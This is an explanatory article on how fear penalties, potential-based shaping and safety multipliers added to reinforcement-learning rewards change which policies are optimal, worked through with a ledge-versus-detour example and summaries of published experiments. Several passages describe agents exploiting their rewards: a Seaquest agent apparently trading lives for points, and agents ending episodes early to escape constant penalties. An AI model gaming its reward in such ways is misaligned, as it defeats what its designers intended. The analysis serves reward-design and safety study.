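# How danger penalties added to reward change which policies are optimal

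## Rewards, catastrophes and danger estimates

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train game players, robots and language models. Many environments that matter in practice contain catastrophes, which are states the designer wants the agent to never or almost never visit, such as a robot falling over or a car hitting a pedestrian.

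One way to steer an agent away from catastrophes is to estimate how close each state is to one and include that estimate in the reward. The two main ways to do this are a fear penalty, which lowers the reward every time the agent enters a state that looks dangerous, and potential-based shaping, which lowers the reward when danger rises and restores it when danger falls. Either term can lead the agent to avoid danger. The central question is whether the term changes which policy is optimal or only how the agent learns it.

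### Policies and task return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from a state s to a next state s′ after each action, and a reward r for each move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An episode ends when the agent enters a terminal state, which here includes any catastrophe, and the agent receives no further reward.

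Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reads 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.9 plans as if it had a one in ten chance of being out of time at every move. The task return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the original rewards, with no danger term in it:

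J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

A task-optimal policy maximises J. Any finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, as Murphy notes, so in a small problem it is enough to compare fixed routes.

In the example used throughout, an agent starts at S and can take two routes to a goal. The short route crosses a ledge, L, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and falls, a catastrophe, with probability 0.05. The long route is a detour through A and then B, with no risk. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, every other move (including the fall) gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The goal reward is multiplied by γ on the ledge route, which takes two moves, and by γ² on the detour, which takes three.

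J(ledge) = 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55

J(detour) = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

The task-optimal policy therefore takes the ledge, which has an expected return 0.45 higher than the detour's, and falls in one episode out of twenty. This result depends on the discount factor, because the ledge has the higher return only when 0.95γ > γ², or γ < 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the detour's extra step reduces the expected return more than the ledge's 5% chance of losing the prize does. At γ = 0.99, the returns would be about 9.41 for the ledge and 9.80 for the detour, so the agent would take the detour even without a danger term.

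Taking the ledge is the right choice under this reward, because an agent that falls only misses the 10 it would have earned. The designer, however, may think a broken robot much worse than a late one. The same mismatch occurs in current language models. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, point out that when only success earns reward, a long shot always has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback, even where a wrong action can corrupt a database. The detour earns 8.1, but a fallback that earned nothing would have a lower expected reward than a ledge with any chance of success, however small.

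### Why a rare catastrophe gives little signal

A large negative reward attached to the catastrophe itself is hard to learn from, because the agent learns from experience and hardly ever experiences the catastrophe. Falls from the ledge are common by engineering standards, yet twenty crossings in a row pass without one about 36% of the time. After such a run, the agent estimates the ledge's value at 9 instead of 8.55.

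Real failure rates can be far lower. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stay standing, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. There would be fewer than three falls on average in a test as long as the training. They write that, in general, it takes at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. A car company that can tolerate one crash in 100 million miles would have to drive at least that far to check that its cars are safe enough.

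Raising the penalty makes the learning signal noisier without producing more accidents to learn from. According to *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), a designer who wants to hold the probability of an accident to p must set the penalty far above 1/p when ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1. Suppose p is one in a million and the penalty is ten million. The possibility of an accident then lowers the expected return by 10, but the standard deviation of the return is about 10,000. Almost every episode has no accident, and the rare one that does outweighs all the others. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) argues that as failures become rarer, sampled returns cluster around the typical value, and the learner needs many more samples before its value estimates reflect the bad tail.

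An agent can also forget a catastrophe that it has learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studied this in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the return from each action and learn from stored experience. Once the policy avoids a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the training data, and training no longer reinforces avoiding it. In the paper's toy game, Adventure Seeker, the reward grows with height on a hill that ends in a fatal drop. The network quickly learned to turn back in time, but after further training it always moved uphill.

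*Trial without Error* (2017) reports a similar result in the video game Pong. A human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action, and afterwards the agent received negative rewards for such actions instead. It mostly avoided them, but the catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action still fluctuated between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. The catastrophe rate fell only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning by setting its learning rate to zero.

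### What a danger estimate measures

A danger estimate F(s) is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely state s is to lead to a catastrophe soon. The agent can learn from it on ordinary steps, before any catastrophe has happened. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies a related idea to testing language models by giving each input a continuous risk score, such as the probability that the model's response is harmful. These scores are informative even when the test set contains no failures. However, if the scores on common inputs carry little information about the scores on rare ones, no forecaster can use them to predict the rare scores.

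The phrase "likely to lead to a catastrophe" hides an ambiguity. It can refer to what the environment permits. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one that lies within a small number of steps of a catastrophe, counting along the shortest possible path. That number is the fear horizon k (their term is "fear radius"), and the agent's own policy plays no part in the count. Alternatively, the phrase can refer to what the agent will probably do. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a "safety critic" that estimates the discounted probability that a given policy will fail at some later point. Since failure ends the episode, their formula amounts to

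Q(s, a) = E[γ_safe^T]

where T is the number of steps until the failure, and an episode without a failure contributes zero. The separate discount factor γ_safe works as a soft fear horizon, because a distant failure counts for less than a near one. *MESA* (2021) uses essentially the same quantity.

In the ledge example the two readings give quite different numbers (the probabilities below leave out the discount).

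| State | Can the agent fall within 1 step? | Can it fall within 2 steps? | Probability of a fall if the agent prefers the ledge | Probability of a fall if the agent prefers the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | No | Yes | 0.05 | 0 |
| L | Yes | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| B | No | No | 0 | 0 |

L has a danger estimate of 1 if the estimate measures whether a catastrophe is possible, and 0.05 if it measures how probable one is. This twentyfold difference carries over to any penalty that uses the estimate. The probability-based estimate for the start state S also depends on which way the agent will turn.

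If danger is judged only by whether a catastrophe is possible, far too many states can count as dangerous. Every metre of a mountain road is one swerve from the drop, yet a careful driver is in little danger on most of it. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that if every state led directly to every other, all states would be danger states, and they rely on physical environments not being like that. In a footnote, they replace the shortest path with the minimum mean time to reach the catastrophe when transitions are random. By that measure, the ledge no longer counts as close to the fall, because nineteen in twenty crossings end at the goal without a fall.

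Their learned estimate is closer to the probable reading than their definition is. The fear model trains on the agent's episodes, with the last k states before a catastrophe as examples of danger and earlier states as examples of safety. A state scores high if past policies reached a catastrophe soon after visiting it.

The critic's estimates also depend on which past policies supplied its training data. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from an early, reckless policy makes the critic too pessimistic, because a cautious action looks unsafe when careless ones followed it. They therefore train the critic on data from policies that it already constrains. Uesato and colleagues had too few failures to train a predictor, because their fully trained humanoid rarely fell. They used data from earlier versions of the agent instead, assuming that these fell more often but in related ways. Some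 error in the overall level of predicted risk was acceptable, because searching for failures mainly requires identifying which situations are riskier than others.

Errors in the danger estimate F matter more in a reward term, because the term trades danger against task reward. If F is too high by the same factor in every state, a smaller penalty corrects the error, but if it is too high in only some states, it distorts the comparison between routes, and no single penalty size can correct that. Some designers accept a bias deliberately. The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) overestimates the probability of failure so that the agent explores cautiously.

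### Two ways of adding danger to the reward

With a danger estimate in hand, the two additions to the reward on a move from s to s′ look like this:

| Method | Term added to the reward |
|---|---|
| Fear penalty | −λF(s′) |
| Potential-based shaping | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = −λF(s) |

The penalty weight λ sets the size of the fear penalty when F = 1. Lipton and colleagues introduced this penalty in their intrinsic fear algorithm. The shaping term comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), where the potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. The danger potential is Φ(s) = −λF(s), which makes the shaping term λF(s) − γλF(s′).

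The two formulas look similar but have very different effects over several steps. Suppose λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent walks from a safe state with F = 0 into a region where F = 0.5, stays there for a while, and walks out again. The fear penalty subtracts 0.5 from the reward on entry and on each further step inside, and adds nothing on exit. The danger potential subtracts 0.45 on entry, adds 0.05 on each further step inside because of discounting, and adds 0.5 on exit.

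Adding terms to a reward is generally risky. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that lack the potential-based form, and proved that terms with this form leave the optimal policies unchanged under certain conditions. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) call two reward functions equivalent if they give the same optimal policies for all transition probabilities. In the simplest case, one function is the other multiplied by a positive number. The question for any danger term is therefore whether adding it produces an equivalent reward function.

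The danger exposure of a policy, D(π), is the expected discounted sum of the danger estimates an agent encounters when following it. An agent with a fear penalty maximises J(π) − λD(π), where J(π) is the task return, and a policy that does so is a penalised optimum. At λ = 0, a penalised optimum is a task-optimal policy.

In the ledge example, the fear penalty applies only on entry into non-terminal states. (The algorithm of Lipton and colleagues also subtracts the full λ on a step that ends an episode, but the example omits this.) The agent starts at S and never enters it, A and B have F = 0, and the goal and the fall are both terminal, so only entering L is penalized. This happens on the first move, where there is no discounting, so D(ledge) = F(L) and D(detour) = 0. Whether the penalty is enough to overturn the ledge's lead of 0.45 depends on λ and on whether F(L) represents a possible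 fall or a probable one.

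## How a fear penalty is learned and applied

A fear penalty needs a danger estimate, and in most environments nobody can write one down in advance. In a 2016 paper, revised in 2018, Lipton and colleagues proposed a way to learn the estimate while the agent trains. They call the algorithm intrinsic fear because the penalty comes from a model inside the agent, not from the environment.

The fear penalty was designed to stop deep Q-networks from forgetting catastrophes that the agent no longer meets. In a small problem, the agent can keep its return estimates in a table, where the entry for a cliff edge stays the same while the agent avoids the cliff. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so training on safe states can gradually overwrite what it learned about dangerous ones. A large negative reward does not solve this, because the network trains on a replay buffer, a store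 of past moves that usually discards the oldest, and the reward is discarded along with the catastrophe.

### The algorithm step by step

The agent trains two networks at once. One is the Q-network. The other is the fear model, a classifier that supplies the danger estimate F. Each turn of training has four steps:

1. The agent acts, usually taking the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one, and stores the move in the replay buffer.
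2. If the move ends in a catastrophe, the agent copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. An episode shorter than k steps goes entirely into the danger buffer.
3. The agent draws a batch of moves from the replay buffer and updates the Q-network towards a target that includes the fear penalty.
4. The agent draws a batch of states, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0, and updates F to predict the labels.

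Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep every example in the danger buffer, which supplies half of each batch in step 4. The fear model therefore keeps training on old catastrophes long after the replay buffer has discarded them. The Q-network can still forget the danger, but if the agent drifts back towards the cliff, the penalty starts k steps before the edge, so the Q-network can relearn the danger without another fall.

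The equal split in step 4 also inflates the estimates. Suppose one in 1,000 stored states comes shortly before a catastrophe, but one particular state does so one time in 100. A classifier that fits the balanced batches perfectly would give that state a score of about 0.91 instead of 0.01. Lipton and colleagues describe F as the probability of a catastrophe within k moves, but with balanced batches it is closer to a ranking of states by danger.

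In the ledge example with k = 1, F(L) approaches 1 even though nineteen crossings in twenty succeed. The ledge L enters the danger buffer after every fall but never enters the safe buffer. The published pseudocode adds states from episodes without a catastrophe to the safe buffer only after the agent has moved more than k steps past them, and a successful crossing ends the episode before that happens.

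The fear penalty enters through the target in step 3. For a move from s to s′ with reward r, the printed target is

r − λ, if s′ is terminal

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), otherwise

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Ordinary Q-learning multiplies this maximum by the discount factor γ, and the printed target leaves γ out. The omission is probably a slip, because the paper includes γ both in its account of ordinary Q-learning and in its theorems. It would matter if an implementation copied it. Without discounting, the ledge returns 9.5 and the detour 10, so the agent would take the detour with no fear penalty at all. With γ restored, the target matches the objective J(π) − λD(π), apart from the charge on terminal states.

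The target subtracts the full penalty λ at every terminal state, whether or not it is a catastrophe. This does little harm in tasks where only a catastrophe ends the episode, such as Adventure Seeker. In a task where success also ends the episode, the target penalizes success too. If λ is 40 and the reward for reaching the goal is 10, reaching the goal yields −30, and an agent that can wander safely forever does better by never finishing. A designer can avoid this by subtracting λ only when the terminal state is a catastrophe.

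Lipton and colleagues increase the penalty weight linearly from 0 to λ over a fixed number of training steps. They found that this made training with large weights more stable, probably because an untrained fear model gives arbitrary scores, and a full-strength penalty would drive the agent away from arbitrary states. The pseudocode applies the rising weight only to terminal states, although the text describes it as applying to the whole penalty. Until the weight reaches λ and the fear model F stops changing, the penalised objective keeps changing, and so does the policy that is optimal under it. The paper's two theorems, which limit how much the penalty and errors in F can reduce return, concern the optimal policy once the fear model is fixed.

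### The experiments

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on two small control problems and three Atari games. In each, they compared it with the same deep Q-network without a fear model.

In Adventure Seeker, the agent's position on the hill is a number between 0 and 1. Each action moves it 0.01 up or down, with random noise of about the same size, and the reward at each step equals the position. The agent falls if it passes either end. It can solve the game with a simple rule of climbing when below a certain height and descending when above it. The plain Q-network stopped following this rule after learning it, but with k = 5, λ = 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

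Although a weight of 40 is very large compared with a reward that never exceeds 1 per step, the agent loses only a few hundredths of reward per step by turning back where the danger states near the top begin. Five uphill steps cover about 0.05 of the hill, so those states begin at about 0.95, or somewhat lower with noise included.

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either edge of the screen. The plain Q-network settled into failing at a constant rate. Lipton and colleagues used a fear horizon of k = 20 after a shorter one had worked on only some runs. The agents with intrinsic fear far outperformed the plain ones.

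A simpler remedy for forgetting, replaying stored catastrophes more often without a fear model, did no better than the plain Q-network. This suggests that the fear model helps by marking the approach to a catastrophe as dangerous.

In both problems the task-optimal policy already avoids catastrophes, because a fall ends the stream of rewards. The fear penalty therefore left the optimum mostly unchanged. It helped a learner prone to forgetting keep a policy that was good under the original reward.

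The Atari games are a less clean test. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and set k = 5 and λ = 0.5. In Asteroids, where the agent shoots asteroids and must avoid colliding with them, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the catastrophe rate. In Freeway, a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. The plain Q-network explored at random and scored no points in several thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

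The result was different in Seaquest, where the agent swims underwater, shoots fish for points and must surface for oxygen. Intrinsic fear raised the agent's score, but it lost lives at about the same rate as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a style of play that sacrifices lives for points. A fear penalty allows this because it lowers the reward in dangerous states without forbidding them, so the optimal policy still enters them wherever the extra points outweigh the penalty.

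The scores don't show whether the penalty changed which policy was optimal in these games. An agent could score higher because it progressed faster towards the same optimal policy, or because the penalty made a different policy optimal and that policy was easier to learn. The Seaquest results do show that a higher score under a fear penalty is not evidence of safer behaviour.

### Multiplying the reward by a safety estimate

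A fear penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for a dangerous step whether the task reward is large or zero. Several later algorithms instead multiply the task reward by a safety estimate, so the reduction for danger is proportional to the task reward.

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, assume that unsafe steps carry a cost and that the designer sets a budget for the total. They train a critic to estimate Q_c(s, a), the probability that the agent stays within the budget after taking action a in state s. The new reward is

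r(s, a) × Q_c(s, a)^m

where the exponent m sets how severe the discount is.

If any fall breaks the budget, Q_c is 0.95 on the ledge. With m = 1, the ledge route returns 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.12 and the detour still returns 8.1, so the ledge is still optimal, but its lead shrinks from 0.45 to 0.02. With m = 2, the ledge returns 7.72 and the detour becomes optimal. The multiplier can therefore change which route is optimal, and m plays a role similar to that of λ.

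Mhamed and Gu give two examples. In one, the risky action breaks the budget half the time and the alternative never does. In the other, even the safer action breaks it 30% of the time. The values they report correspond to returns of 200 for the risky action and 20 for the alternative before any discount, which give the following discounted returns.

| Exponent m | Risky action (200, safe 50% of the time) | Alternative (20, always safe) | Alternative (20, safe 70% of the time) |
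|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 14 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Infinite | 0 | 20 | 0 |

An exponent of m = 4 is enough to change the decision when the alternative is perfectly safe. With the 70% alternative, m = 4 is too small and m = 8 is enough, but an infinite exponent reduces the return of both actions to zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Mhamed and Gu prove that an infinite exponent makes the optimal policy perfectly safe, but this result only makes sense if some perfectly safe policy earns a reward.

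When rewards are non-negative, this discount can only lower a policy's return, and it doesn't change the return of a perfectly safe policy. A task-optimal policy that is perfectly safe therefore stays optimal. Similarly, a task-optimal policy with zero danger exposure stays optimal under a fear penalty.

The scheme fails when rewards are negative, because multiplying a loss by a number below 1 makes it smaller, and danger then becomes attractive. Mhamed and Gu deal with this by adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative. The constant can change which policy is optimal when episodes differ in length. In the ledge example, adding 1 to the reward of every move raises the ledge's return to 10.45 and the detour's to 10.81. The detour gains more because it has one more move, so the agent would switch to it before the safety estimate had any effect.

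A multiplier also cannot penalize danger on a step with zero reward. Mhamed and Gu add a term that subtracts the cost of unsafe steps, with more weight when the agent is more likely to exceed the budget. This term distinguishes between two actions that are equally likely to exceed the budget when one would exceed it by much more. It also gives the agent something to improve when every available action is unsafe and the multiplier has reduced all rewards to zero. In four simulated tasks with a ball-shaped robot, their algorithm kept costs lower than the methods they compared it with, and its final return was similar in most tasks and higher in one.

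Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, treat gains and losses separately. Their Q_safe is the estimate from the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, so a high value means danger, despite the name. With a weight w, the reward becomes

(1 − w Q_safe) r, if r is zero or positive

w Q_safe r, if r is negative

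and a failure replaces the reward with −C, where C is a large number. A gain shrinks as danger rises, and a loss grows. But when Q_safe is zero, a loss disappears completely. A robot that pays one unit of battery per step would pay nothing in perfectly safe states, so a safe detour of any length would cost it no battery. This rule can change the optimum even when every policy under comparison is perfectly safe.

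Some of the caution comes from the charge C. In the ledge example, with w = 1 and no discounting inside the critic, the multiplier alone leaves the ledge ahead of the detour by the same 0.02 as before. The chance of a fall reduces that advantage by 0.045 × C, so C = 1 is enough to make the detour optimal.

Honari and colleagues prove that, for suitable values of w and C, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one. An action is unsafe here if it leads to a failure or to an irrecoverable state, from which every course of action ends in failure. The theorem does not rule out the ledge, since an agent standing on it usually reaches the goal. The guaranteed gap between safe and unsafe returns can be tuned, and a smaller gap puts more emphasis on performance.

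They tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, including running below a speed limit and turning an egg in a robotic hand without crushing it. They removed the usual bonus for staying alive so that the task reward would not already encourage safety. In two tasks, their method had higher returns and fewer failures than six other methods. In three more, it failed less often at a comparable return, and in the remaining two it had higher returns and nearly the best safety record. The best setting of the gap varied by robot. A two-legged walker got higher returns with fewer failures under an aggressive setting, while a four-legged robot needed a more conservative one.

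Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, designed a multiplier that stays out of the way until the agent has almost spent its budget. If x is the cost so far plus the critic's estimate of the cost to come, and d is the budget, the multiplier is

f(x) = (1 − b^(x − d)) × b^d / (b^d − 1)

The reward multiplier equals 1 when the expected cost x is zero, 0 when x reaches the budget d, and a negative number beyond it. With b = 3 and d = 25, the agent keeps 99.6% of its reward at an expected cost of 20 and 67% at 24. The multiplier is −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. A task-optimal policy that exceeds the budget will usually stop being optimal, while policies well inside the budget keep almost exactly their original returns. The rule again depends on positive rewards, because a reward of −1 at an expected cost of 26 would become +2.

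Zhang and Guo start with twice the intended budget and tighten it over the first 50 rounds of training because the critic's early estimates are poor, which is much the same reason Lipton and colleagues phase in λ. Zhang and Guo also let the policy update account for how the agent's choices change the multiplier, and reward rose more slowly when they removed this feature. In six simulated navigation tasks, their agent earned more reward than the two comparison methods that roughly respected the budget, and its costs ended close to the budget of 25. That result is sensible if the designer can tolerate 25 small violations per episode, but poor if each violation is a catastrophe.

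In all three algorithms, the safety estimate depends on the agent's own policy. As the agent becomes more careful, its estimated safety rises and the same action receives more reward. A fear penalty is a fixed function of states and actions once F stops changing, but this new reward still changes with the policy. The optimum therefore depends partly on how well the critic tracks the policy as it changes.

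Training for language models now uses a similar idea. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that combines a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. This is meant to change which response is best, so that when a direct answer would score badly on safety, the model gets more reward by helping indirectly, such as by offering a safe alternative. Unlike a danger estimate, the safety score is based on the finished response and does not require predicting what will happen later.

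### Penalising what resembles a remembered danger

The fear model of Lipton and colleagues can predict catastrophes only after the agent has experienced some. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to remove this requirement by giving the agent examples of danger in advance. They trained a network with an external memory to distinguish 38 short image sequences, each showing three steps towards a fatal state, from 38 sequences of harmless movement.

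During reinforcement learning, this network compares the agent's last few observations with its memory and outputs the probability that they show dangerous behaviour. If the probability passes a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward proportional to that probability, on top of the task reward. This additive penalty can change the optimal policy in the same way as intrinsic fear, but it depends on a short sequence of observations, so the agent can be penalised at a position when walking towards danger but not when walking away.

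Sanchez and colleagues tested the method in a simulated street scene, where the agent sees only what is in front of it and must reach a goal without leaving the pavement. Stepping off ends the episode without a penalty, and each episode lasts at most 150 steps. The figures below are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Episode length (steps) | Total fear penalty per episode | Task reward per episode |
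|---|---|---|---|
| No fear penalty | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty from single images | 61 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Penalty from sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Penalty from sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Penalty from sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, the agent survived longer than without a fear penalty, but it almost never reached the goal. Earlier methods that started from a known good policy averaged a task reward of 0.77 in the same environment. These averages support the claim that a few examples can teach an agent to avoid a danger it has not yet met, which is narrower than Sanchez and colleagues' claim that their agent can solve the task.

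The agent that judged danger from single images died sooner than the agent with no fear at all. Its network gave every state at least a small danger score, so the agent received a penalty on every step, averaging about 0.49. Sanchez and colleagues explain that this constant penalty for staying alive made it optimal to end the episode. Over 150 steps, the penalties would add up to about 73, far more than the reward for reaching the goal.

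Lipton and colleagues subtract λ for a fatal ending, which makes this escape less attractive but does not always rule it out. Suppose the fear model in Adventure Seeker gave every safe state a score of 0.1. With λ = 40, each step would bring a penalty of 4 and a reward of at most 1. Ignoring discounting, the agent would lose at least 42 over fourteen more steps on the hill, compared with 40 if it jumped off.

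## How much task return a fear penalty can cost

The first of two theorems by Lipton and colleagues bounds how much task return an agent can lose by following a policy that is optimal under the penalised reward. The bound depends on the penalty weight and on how often a task-optimal policy enters danger states.

### The first theorem

The theorem uses a normalised return, η(π) = (1 − γ)J(π). Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the discounted sum of rewards into a weighted average reward per step, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, η does too. Let π* be a task-optimal policy and π̃ a penalised optimum. If π* is in danger states with probability at most ε, then

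η(π*) − η(π̃) ≤ λε

The proof has three steps:

1. Run π* under the penalised reward. It pays at most λ on a step into a danger state and nothing elsewhere, so it still earns at least η(π*) − λε.
2. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalised reward, it earns at least as much as π* does there.
3. The penalty can only lower a return, so the task return of π̃ is at least as high as its penalised return.

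Step 3 ignores the penalties that π̃ itself pays, and including them gives a sharper bound. By definition π̃ maximises J − λD, so J(π̃) − λD(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λD(π*), which rearranges to

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ λ[D(π*) − D(π̃)]

The agent loses at most λ in task return for each unit of danger exposure it avoids. Lipton and colleagues' proof has a similar expression just before the end, but they drop the π̃ term to get the simpler λε.

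Dividing the theorem's limit by 1 − γ converts it to unnormalised return. With λ = 0.5 (the weight in the Atari experiments), ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the normalised limit is 0.005, or 0.5 out of a possible 100 in unnormalised return.

The argument does not require rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound also holds in the ledge example, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. That assumption only sets the scale for judging whether a given λ is large or small.

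The limit is tightest when ε is the discounted share of steps that π* spends in danger states. The theorem also holds if ε is the probability that π* ever enters a danger state, because the share can't exceed that probability, but the limit can then be much looser. For example, the ledge route enters L once in every episode. At γ = 0.9, using the probability gives ε = 1 and a limit of 10λ, while using the discounted share gives ε = 0.1 and a limit of λ.

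### When the penalty costs nothing

If some task-optimal policy has zero danger exposure, the penalty does not reduce task return. The right-hand side of the exposure bound is then zero or negative, and the left-hand side can't be negative, so both must be zero. The penalised optimum is therefore also task-optimal and has zero exposure. The penalty only breaks ties among task-optimal policies, in favour of those that avoid the reported danger.

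All of this holds even if the danger estimate is inaccurate, because the limit λD(π*) depends only on the danger that F assigns along π*. A false alarm raises the limit if and only if it occurs on π*.

Dangers that the fear model misses can lower the limit on lost task return but never raise it. A model that gave every state a score of zero would not reduce task return, but it would also give no protection. The theorem bounds lost return but does not bound the number of catastrophes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the learned policy's total shortfall, with one term proportional to the error in the estimated harm rate, and then derives a separate bound on how much more harm the policy does than the optimal one.

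A learned model rarely outputs exactly zero, so in practice ε should be the average score along π*. In the more successful Cart-Pole runs, the fear model's scores were often between 0.1 and 0.5. An average of 0.1 affects the limit as much as spending a tenth of the time in states that score 1, even if the pole never comes close to falling.

If the task never ends, a constant background score does less harm than this suggests, because it adds the same exposure to every policy and cancels in the difference D(π*) − D(π̃). It doesn't cancel when policies can end the episode at different times, so the score could lead the Adventure Seeker agent to jump off the hill.

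Setting F = 1 at the end of an episode extends the exposure bound to cover the published algorithm's penalty of λ at terminal states. But a policy that succeeds by reaching a goal also ends the episode, so it has positive exposure and the guarantee of zero loss no longer applies to it, no matter how safe its route is.

### Comparing with other policies

The derivation of the exposure bound works for any policy π in place of π*:

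J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ λ[D(π) − D(π̃)]

So no policy with the same exposure as π̃, or less, has a higher task return. A fear penalty gives the designer the best policy available at some level of exposure, but the designer cannot tell in advance from λ what that level will be. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from the level instead, with a driving agent that seeks high task performance while keeping its average fear within a tolerable range. The agent's value estimates include a fear term weighted by λ.

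Comparing with other policies can also give a much tighter limit. Dropping D(π̃) from the inequality leaves J(π̃) ≥ J(π) − λD(π), so the loss is at most

[J(π*) − J(π)] + λD(π)

for whichever π makes this smallest. A policy that earns slightly less than π* but stays clear of danger can be a better yardstick than π* itself.

In the ledge example with λ = 1 and F(L) = 1, the ledge route earns 8.55 − 1 = 7.55 after the penalty, while the detour still earns 8.1. The agent therefore takes the detour and loses 0.45 of task return. The table compares the actual loss with the limit λD(π*) at several settings.

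| λ | F(L) | Penalised optimum | Actual loss | Limit λD(π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | Ledge | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | Detour | 0.45 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | Detour | 0.45 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.05 | Ledge | 0 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.05 | Detour | 0.45 | 2 |

The limit on the loss grows with λ, but the actual loss stays at 0.45 once the agent has switched from the ledge to the detour. The detour earns 0.45 less than the ledge and has no exposure, so the loss can't exceed 0.45 at any λ.

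*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) uses the same argument for a different penalty. The agent trains in a model of the environment built from a fixed set of recorded data. At each step, the reward is reduced by λu, where u is an upper bound on the model's error at that step. If U(π) is the discounted sum of u along policy π, the learned policy earns at least J(π) − 2λU(π) in the real environment, for every π. The factor is 2 because the penalty lowers π's return by λU(π), and π's return in the model may already be lower than its real return by up to the same amount.

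The experiments only partly support the argument that the learned policy should do about as well as the policy that recorded the data, or better. The argument is that the model should be accurate where the recording policy went. On a simulated hopping robot, with data from an expert and a partly trained policy, MOPO scored 23.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while imitating the data scored 111.9. On the more varied "mixed" datasets, MOPO had the highest scores on all three robots.

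The poor result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the implementation replaces u with a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to exceed the true error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and tune λ by hand. Like the fear theorems, this theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum of the penalised problem, which a neural network may not do.

Later work on recorded data uses the same comparison. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) applies it to heart-support devices. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a separate loss, proportional to λ/(1 − γ), for errors in the estimate used to compute the penalty.

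### How large the loss can be

Normalised return lies between 0 and 1, so a limit of 1 or more on the loss is uninformative. At λ = 40, the weight in Adventure Seeker, Theorem 1 is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.025, which means π* must spend less than one step in 40 in danger states. For the theorem to guarantee a loss of at most 5% of the maximum return, π* would have to spend less than about one step in 800 in those states.

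A task-optimal agent in Adventure Seeker may well fail that test, because the reward is highest next to the drop. Here too, a more useful comparison is with an agent that turns back at a height of 0.9. It earns at most about 0.1 less per step than one that climbs further, and it almost never drifts into the danger states. If the fear model scores the states around 0.9 at zero, the normalised loss is at most about 0.1, even with λ = 40. But with a weight that large, scoring those states at only 0.01 instead of zero would raise the limit by 0.4.

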